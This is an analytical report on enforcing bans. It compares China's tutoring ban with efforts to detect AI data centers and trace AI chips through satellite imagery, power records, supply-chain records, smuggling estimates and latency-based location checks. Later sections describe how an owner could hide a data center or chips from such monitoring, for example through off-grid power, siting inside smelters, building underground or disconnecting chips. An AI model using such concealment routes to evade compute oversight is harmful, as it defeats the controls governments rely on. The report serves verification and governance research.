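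Rewards give people outside the arrangement between a family and a tutor a reason to report it. A stranger can photograph pupils leaving a tutoring centre late at night and claim a reward, but can't see a lesson in a flat. The family and the tutor know most about that lesson, and a parent who reports the tutor receives one reward but loses the lessons. A neighbour might notice the same young woman arriving every Tuesday, but neighbours who are paid for reports may also report innocent visitors, such as cousins and piano teachers.

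Curfews and informants therefore work best against businesses that are already fairly visible. A tutoring business that has to close early can send its teachers to pupils' homes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 study of the curfew by Choi and Choi, subtitled "Lessons from another failure".

### What happened to tutoring in strictly policed cities

Nobody can count hidden lessons directly, so researchers have asked families about them. Liu and colleagues commissioned an online survey in October 2023 and kept 10,120 responses from mothers of schoolchildren. Each mother reported her child's tutoring for every year from 2019 to 2023. The share of children in grades 1 to 9 with any tutoring, including art and sport, rose from 38% in 2019 to 66% in 2023.

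Such a rise could have many causes, so Liu and colleagues compared cities that enforced the ban with different degrees of effort. For each city, they counted official web pages and news articles that mentioned undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or public disclosures in connection with double reduction. They counted separately for the last five months of 2021, for 2022 and for 2023. Half of the counts were 137 or lower, and the highest were near 1,200.

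They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose tutoring rose from 40% to 60% in strict cities and from 40% to 54% in lax ones. The strict cities gained 20 percentage points and the lax ones 14, so the method attributes the remaining 6 points to strictness. In simplified form, the calculation fits the equation

tutoring = *a* × enforcement + child effect + year effect + other factors + error

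The child effect covers everything about a child that stays the same over time, such as lasting differences in ability. The year effect covers changes that happened across the whole country at once. The other factors include household income and local Covid-19 cases. After accounting for all of these, *a* measures the extra tutoring that goes with extra enforcement.

Children in stricter cities, those with 600 to 800 mentions, were 6.6 percentage points more likely to have tutoring than children in cities with fewer than 200. Among children who had tutoring, the share with individual lessons was 5.6 points higher in the stricter cities, while the share attending institutions did not clearly differ. In the strictest cities, with over 1,000 mentions, the gap in enrolment was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that anxious parents sought more tutoring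 as enforcement increased, until there were too few tutors to meet the demand. The poorest quarter of families did not increase their tutoring, and the mothers' reports showed a slight fall in their children's class rankings.

Liu and colleagues also report that families in stricter cities spent 18% to 62% more on tutoring. This probably restates the enrolment result. The calculation uses the logarithm of spending and includes families that spent nothing. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers often add one yuan to every figure. Going from nothing to 10,000 yuan then raises the logarithm of a family's spending by 9.2. If an extra 6.6% of families did that and the rest changed nothing, the average would rise by 0.61, almost exactly the 0.62 behind the largest estimate. This is little evidence that families who already had tutors paid more.

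The enrolment result has weaknesses too. A city with a lot of illegal tutoring will have more articles about violations, so tutoring may have raised the enforcement count instead of enforcement affecting tutoring. When Liu and colleagues used only official policy documents, the effect on enrolment shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, though the effect on individual lessons remained at 3.1 points. They repeated the analysis with an older national survey, which had a much smaller sample, and found no significant effects.

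The mix of lessons in the survey also changed little between 2019 and 2023. The share of tutored children who had individual lessons went from 26% to 24%, and the share who attended an institution went from 83% to 87% (some did both). Many of those institutions may have been teaching art or sport lawfully, but a national shift into private homes should have raised the share of children with individual lessons.

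### A second survey with the opposite result

Peking University's China Institute for Educational Finance Research surveys households across China about every two years. It found that tutoring fell. The table shows sample averages for tutoring in school subjects from *减负政策的短期效果评估* (Wei 2024), an assessment of the ban's short-term effects. The last column is average spending divided by the share of pupils who took lessons.

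| Survey | Pupils with subject tutoring | Average spending, all pupils (yuan) | Spending per tutored pupil (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38.0% | 2,256 | 5,900 |
| 2019 | 24.3% | 2,022 | 8,300 |
| 2021, before the ban | 24.3% | 2,454 | 10,100 |
| 2022 | 17.4% | 1,508 | 8,700 |
| 2023 | 13.7% | 1,625 | 11,900 |

More than half of the fall in participation happened before 2019, after an earlier campaign against tutoring companies, but the ban also seems to have had an effect. Wei compares similar families before and after the ban and estimates that it reduced participation by 6 to 8 percentage points, while tutoring in art and sport did not change significantly. Lockdowns in 2022 may account for some of that fall, but participation was even lower in 2023.

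Spending per tutored pupil rose by about 17% between 2021 and 2023, and Wei (魏, 2025), in *《中国教育财政家庭调查报告（2023）》导论*, finds the increase strongest among high-income families. Tutors working in secret may have charged more because of the risk. A separate survey of 3,633 parents, cited by Wei (2024), found that some demand had moved underground and prices had risen. But average spending per tutored pupil would also rise if families who spent little on tutoring stopped and those who spent a lot continued, even if no tutor raised prices.

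The two surveys differ partly because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues compare strict cities with lax ones, and their year effect removes any change that the ban caused everywhere. In principle, tutoring could have fallen across the country but fallen less in strict cities. This difference in method cannot explain the whole conflict, because mothers in their survey also reported a large national rise.

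The choice of families probably explains more. Liu and colleagues used an online panel that overrepresents developed regions, and mothers interested in tutoring may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire with "Double Reduction" in its title. Peking University's survey includes many rural families, who use less tutoring. In 2023 it found 13.7% of pupils in subject tutoring and 13.5% in other kinds, so at most about 27% had any tutoring, compared with 66% in the online survey. Definitions can also change such figures considerably. A 2022 survey by Beijing Normal University found a similar share of pupils in subject tutoring, 16.5%, but 36.7% in other tutoring, compared with Peking University's 13.5%.

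The mothers were also recalling lessons from as long as four years earlier. If they forgot some of them, tutoring would appear to rise even if it had not. Peking University asked families about the previous year in each round, so its pre-ban figures come from answers given at the time.

Parents might also hide banned lessons from an interviewer, which would make the fall look larger than it was. But if participation had stayed at 24.3%, about 44% of the families with tutors would have had to deny it in 2023. Some probably did, but it is hard to believe that so many did, so the fall in participation is better supported than the rise.

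In Wei's 2024 analysis, the ban significantly reduced subject tutoring only for families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income. The richest fifth, who could still afford tutors at home, showed no significant change. But one-to-one teaching made up only about 10% of out-of-school tutoring in 2023, and the share provided by commercial businesses had risen since 2017. Much of the remaining tutoring therefore probably took place on premises or platforms that officials could have inspected. Even there, a banned lesson could pass for a lawful one because of its course title or the pupil's age.

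## Finding AI data centers by their power, cooling and buildings

A large AI data center is harder to hide than a tutoring session, because whoever runs 100,000 AI chips has to house them, supply them with more electricity than a small city uses, and get rid of the heat. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore begin with the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that a government can find it, keep it from somebody, and measure it. Officials can count chips and add up their operations per second, but they have no such measure for the skill of a research team. The paper compares chips with uranium because of these three properties.

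Since then, researchers using public sources have tested how detectable computing power is by looking for the buildings that hold it.

### From a news report to a count of chips

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts first find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they were searching for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio and found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

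Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. These pollute the air, so the builder normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the site's address and owner. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, although many of the largest AI sites now install much less backup.

The analysts then look for three features in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse may be just as big, but it has loading bays and trucks around its edges instead.

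Cooling equipment is the most useful of these features because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. The analysts count the units and calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

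IT power is the electricity the computers use. The overhead is somewhat more than 1 because power supplies and lights also give off heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 megawatts.

The last step converts power into chips:

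number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, including the server's other parts. That is 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so the servers for 100,000 H100s draw up to about 130 megawatts. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment in the hall, which raises the total to about 145 megawatts. Cooling and other losses bring the whole site to between 175 and 205 megawatts at its peak.

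An analyst who sees only the outside does this calculation in reverse, from power to chips. If the cooling equipment suggests 145 megawatts of IT power and the chips are H100s, the building holds about 100,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so the real number of chips is probably between 71,000 and 140,000.

The errors could be larger at a site that nobody has described in public. Epoch's analysts adjusted their model to fit the sites they used to check it, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. They also mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and noticed only because the model's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts was too high for a building of that size.

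### The largest known sites

These five sites have the most IT power in Epoch AI's list from late November 2026. The last column is computing power divided by electrical power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
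| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

These sites grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the data center of that name at 946 megawatts in August and projected 1,531 megawatts for early 2027. Still, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. A government that noticed the land being cleared would have at least several months to find out who was building and why.

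The table also shows that a site's computing power depends heavily on its type of chip. Amazon's site has 26% more electrical power than Abilene but 20% less computing power, because Amazon uses its own chips. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it looks at who owns the site and what that company recently bought, which doesn't help with a hidden site whose owner is unknown. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study computing power, argued in late 2024 that one can learn little from satellite images about the number or type of chips, or about power use. Epoch has since shown that the power can be estimated fairly well, but the objection still holds for the chips in an undeclared building.

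When Epoch AI's catalogue opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. People still cite that figure to show how little outsiders can see. A year later, Epoch AI estimated the catalogue's coverage at 45%, with a likely range of 30% to 78%. The share rose mainly because the analysts looked at more places.

Much of the remaining 55% is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts when complete, though its threshold is lower outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find, and together they could hold many chips.

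### Ajman, Memphis and Inner Mongolia

Epoch's analysts usually know roughly where to look, so their success overstates what a search for undeclared sites would find. The same is true of two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The first follows a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed ground. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows bare earth where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel was still going up in August. Satellite images were a good check on the company's claims. But an analyst could not have predicted a data center from an image taken in May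 2024, before any announcement, which shows only two fenced yards and some temporary storage units.

The second case is Colossus 1, which xAI, now SpaceXAI, built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and an image from October shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists also used the images to compare a new substation with one of known capacity, and inferred that the new one could supply about 150 megawatts, which agreed with the local utility's plans.

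In both cases the address was public. The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and that even very large ones may look too generic to identify. Price is a smaller obstacle, at least for a large state. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one complete set for China would cost between $140 million and a few billion dollars. Someone would then have to identify the data centers in those images.

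Once a foreign observer knows where a data center is, satellite images can help show whether its buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing land. The analysts concluded that one building was running in June 2025 because its cooling fans left coloured smears in an image. Satellites often record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so only moving fans smear. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above the same building. A neighbouring building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they judged that it was not yet fully working.

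By August 2026 they put the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt, which is roughly 40% of the figure for Colossus 2. If an analyst found a building with 145 megawatts of IT power but did not know whose chips were inside, the building could hold between about 69,000 H100-equivalents, at Huawei's ratio, and 172,000, at Colossus 2's ratio.

Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. The company SatVu sells images in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that these images show cooling systems and substations starting up, often days or weeks before any public announcement. This is advertising and gives no error rates. One of its examples is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where the heat shows which parts of the electrical yard are in use, but heat alone isn't enough to distinguish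 a mine from an AI data center. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take 600,000 of them. Thermal images are therefore more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

### The 10-megawatt limit

How small can a data center be before satellites miss it? Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment begins to look like everyone else's:

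| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Usual cooling | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The smallest of these fits inside a 12-metre container.

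The evidence for the size limit on detection comes mostly from a classifier for recognising data centers that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four sites are also very few, and a program that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

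Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number is based on this single analysis, and that a search with more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. They also point out that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, which supports the number.

The paper doesn't give the classifier's false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when data centers are rare among the buildings searched. In the United States, about 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data center needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a cooling tower next to a building of that size is unusual. But a search of a million small buildings would still find 30,000 with cooling towers. An analyst would have to distinguish the tall arrays on the ground beside a data center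 from the smaller units on the roofs of ordinary buildings.

A site at the limit of 10 megawatts of IT power is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, it would run about 12,000 H100-equivalents, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 125 such sites. As chips improve, though, 10 megawatts will run more computation, and a dangerous training run may come to need less computation.

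Whether the limit is low enough therefore depends on the rule a government wants to enforce. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a compute threshold. Anthony Aguirre's would prohibit systems faster than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s on Epoch's measure. Satellites could probably find those if the owner didn't hide them. Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as six bitcoin mining machines. Satellites won't find that in an office building, so such a rule has to rely on records of who has the chips.

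### Electricity records and private power plants

A government can also search domestic power companies' records for steady demand, as it can for bitcoin mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. Even with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants added, one country's list of large sites would be short enough for inspectors to visit every address. At 1 megawatt, there could be as many as 30,000 data centers worldwide, and hospitals, hotels and cold stores have similar demand. At 100 kilowatts, a data center could pass unnoticed among millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

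Bitcoin mines are on the same list. American energy statisticians have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A farm of 10,000 mining machines uses about as much electricity as 22,000 H100s with their supporting equipment, so an analyst with only the electricity bills may not be able to tell a bitcoin mine from an AI data center.

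Grid records are much less useful to outsiders. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, could download public lists of planned power plants but found no such list for data centers (*How we identified 500+ planned data centers*). Developers often apply through companies whose names don't identify them, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. A government can require these companies to disclose their owners, at least on its own territory.

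An owner can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site. xAI powered up Colossus 1 in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived, according to Cleanview. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, and xAI had asked for another 150. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* put the site's IT power at 340 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the grid was then supplying the full 300 megawatts and the site was running at full capacity, the utility's records would not have shown at least 40 megawatts of its power use, and probably more than 100.

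For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines on the site of a former power station across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and sent the electricity to the data center over its own lines. An official who relied on the Memphis utility's records would not see that supply.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a fairly easy way to hide a data center of any size, and they expect it to become more common under policies that encourage data centers to generate their own power. Their view seems right for a 10-megawatt site, where a few generators would look like ordinary backup. It is less convincing for a site of several hundred megawatts, because the turbines need permits and a gas supply, and their exhaust stacks are visible from above. In Memphis, people could count them from a plane. A foreign government wouldn't have access to the utility's records anyway, so a private power plant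 may make a large site easier for it to spot.

### Sites built to be hidden

So far, most owners of AI data centers haven't minded being found. If an owner tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though this would be difficult at the top of that range. They give no success rates because hardly any public research has tested deliberate concealment.

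Some data centers lack the most useful signature, visible cooling equipment, even though nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Someone building a secret site might still accept the extra cost of hiding the cooling equipment, or of running the chips more slowly so that they need less cooling.

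A developer could also build inside a plant that already uses a lot of electricity, as some Chinese bitcoin miners did. A 50-megawatt data center inside a 500-megawatt smelter would raise the plant's demand by a tenth, but a change in the smelter's output could cause the same rise. The data center's heat would be hard to distinguish from the heat of the furnaces.

An underground data center would be hidden from satellite photographs, but the builder would still have to dispose of the excavated earth, bring in power and release the heat somewhere. Seismic sensors can detect vibrations from cooling compressors and fans only from nearby, and the owner can dampen those vibrations. Internet traffic reveals little because the chips exchange their results inside the site, and the owner can disconnect the training network from the internet entirely.

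A government needs permission to inspect a building in a rival country, either from the rival or under a treaty. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspected site that its owner has not declared. The inspectors still need to know where the site is, and if satellites can't find it, they may have to rely on an informant or chip sales records.

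## Tracing AI chips and estimating how many could be hidden

If satellites can't find a data center, an enforcer can try to trace the chips that go into it. A builder can buy land, generators and cooling units from many suppliers, but almost every advanced AI chip passes through the same few companies. Tutoring has no comparable supply chain to trace, because a tutor needs no special equipment.

### From the wafer to the rack

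Machines use light to print a chip's pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that print with it. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which the processor needs to receive data fast enough. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale.

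Each company keeps records so that it can bill customers and trace faults. A typical Nvidia H100 would leave these:

| Stage | What happens | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC prints processors on a wafer | Nvidia's order, count of wafers |
| Packaging | TSMC joins each processor to its memory | Memory deliveries, test results, serial number |
| Assembly | A server maker puts eight chips in a server | Purchase order, server's serial number |
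| Shipping | A freight company takes the server to the buyer | Packing list, customs declaration |
| Installation | The operator connects the server | Delivery receipt, software registration |

An auditor can check these records against one another. An H100 has five working stacks of memory. Suppose the three memory makers had sold five million stacks for H100s, but Nvidia reported only 900,000 finished chips. Half a million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some would have failed in testing, but TSMC would have counted those too. To hide the rest, several companies in different countries would have to falsify their figures so that they matched.

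Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new chip from fabrication to a monitored data center, normally refuse transfers elsewhere, and halt production at any factory it couldn't track. They expect this to work with today's supply chain, since in the worst case governments could close the handful of factories involved. A factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. They argue that even if a secret factory became possible later, it would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

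The analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is a large omission. The Chinese company SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei, and a foreign government can't inspect SMIC's order books without China's consent.

TSMC's records have also failed to identify the real buyer. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (unpackaged processors) from TSMC. TSMC presumably had an accurate count of the dies and a customer's name for each order, but the customer was a front. The United States has since required chip factories to check their customers more carefully.

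### Why the owner's name does not give an address

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a company. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

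That limit holds only if the known owners aren't hiding chips themselves. A company with 500,000 chips could install 450,000 at public sites and 50,000 at a secret one, and the ownership data would look the same. A government could also order such a company to hand over some of its chips.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows that chips can be hard to locate even when their owner is known. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage, so Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed for alleged smuggling, and the company says it obeys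 export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Owners also lease or resell chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. An official with only the record of the first sale would look for those chips in the wrong country.

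Finding a chip at its declared address doesn't show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centers with Nvidia chips (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). On 17 November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies do this.

### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

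Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling since then is the best evidence of how many chips an enforcer can miss when the chips' designer cooperates with it.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The totals show which outcomes are likely if the ranges for the inputs are right.

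The CNAS model has two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large batches directly from chip or server makers, and re-export some of the chips. Inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of orders are based on reported cases where possible.

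A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch's median for 2024 alone was 169,000 chips, fairly close to CNAS's, and it estimated 280,000 for 2025, many of them more powerful than an H100.

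Epoch combined two calculations. The first begins with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then allowed for smuggling that nobody had discovered:

total smuggled = reported chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

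The estimate uses a median of 25% for the share of smuggling that becomes known, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median total is 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, which implies that reported cases account for about 130,000 of them. The total would be 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling becomes known, and about 160,000 if 80% does. The evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

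The second calculation estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then allows for chips that users import themselves. For 2024, Epoch followed CNAS in using a range of 38 to 150 sellers, and assumed that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The median total for both years was 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two calculations roughly agree, but they share some of the same cases and draw on much of the same reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

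Epoch's smuggling report implies that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million chips that the ownership data attribute to it. So most smuggled chips are probably listed elsewhere in the ownership data, perhaps under unknown owners or the company that first bought them.

### Prosecutions and penalties

On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the evidence for one shipment. A purchase order records 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows that they went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards one of Lui's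 partners told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

Lui's alleged scheme would have passed a check of the shipping papers as far as Malaysia, because exporting the chips there required no licence. The illegal step appears in a private email, which investigators can usually get only once they suspect someone. Prosecutors date the shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the buyers may have used the chips for about two years before the arrest.

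The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Epoch AI reports that prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege that only $510 million worth reached China, but other passages in the indictment suggest they believe at least half of the chips did. A co-founder charged in March 2026 has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of newer Nvidia chips.

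These cases show that smugglers can face serious punishment, but the profits are large too. One broker in Epoch's list handled 4,800 H100s that the manufacturer sold for $180 million and that were resold for $230 million, a gain of $50 million before other costs. Under Becker's formula, if he was indifferent to risk and had a 25% chance of punishment, only a penalty above $200 million would deter him. CNAS thinks that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of that size. But it also says that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to any penalty, so the chance of punishment was probably far below 25%.

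Enforcement has also had little money. CNAS estimates the profits from just three reported cases at about $140 million, compared with the government's $55 million a year for enforcing export controls.

Chips can stay in use even after they are found. Commerce Department guidance from 2026 lets companies that bought controlled computing equipment without a licence keep running it until further notice, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026).

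### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its own location by answering a message over the internet. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore times the reply from a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster, so a quick reply rules out China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has been moved, because the network might just be busy. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or a computer left behind in Malaysia could answer for it.

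Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses such delays, together with other server data, to assess whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that customers install the software on their servers and that it has no satellite positioning or remote off switch. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool.

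The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's ownership data. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery but hasn't announced any penalties for those who refuse to cooperate.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. They could track the chips through inspections, written statements from companies or automatic location signals. In March 2026, the industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could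 meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

By November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The act had gained support after reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Congress had still not passed the act by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group, who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

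If the act passes, it would help the government locate chips but not switch them off. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate.

An owner who wants to hide a chip can disconnect it. The lost connection could alert inspectors, but chips also go offline when they break or sit in a warehouse. If 2% of the world's 20.2 million chips were offline at any time for innocent reasons, inspectors would have about 400,000 to account for, and 10,000 hidden chips would add little to that total. The hidden chips would be more noticeable if they all belonged to one owner and went offline in the same week.

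Location checks would be less useful to a government checking on a rival. Huawei's chips don't run Nvidia's software, and China is unlikely to accept an American company's tool as proof of where its chips are. The United States also couldn't rely on statements from Chinese companies if the Chinese government were hiding the chips.

### Chips hidden before an agreement

A government that expects a treaty can start hiding chips before inspectors start counting them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, studied this for *Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centers that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that investigators would find most chips in giant data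 centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in online discussion of the plan, estimates that China could secretly acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the agreement (80% interval). The estimate assumes that China begins one year ahead and runs the effort competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of cheating.

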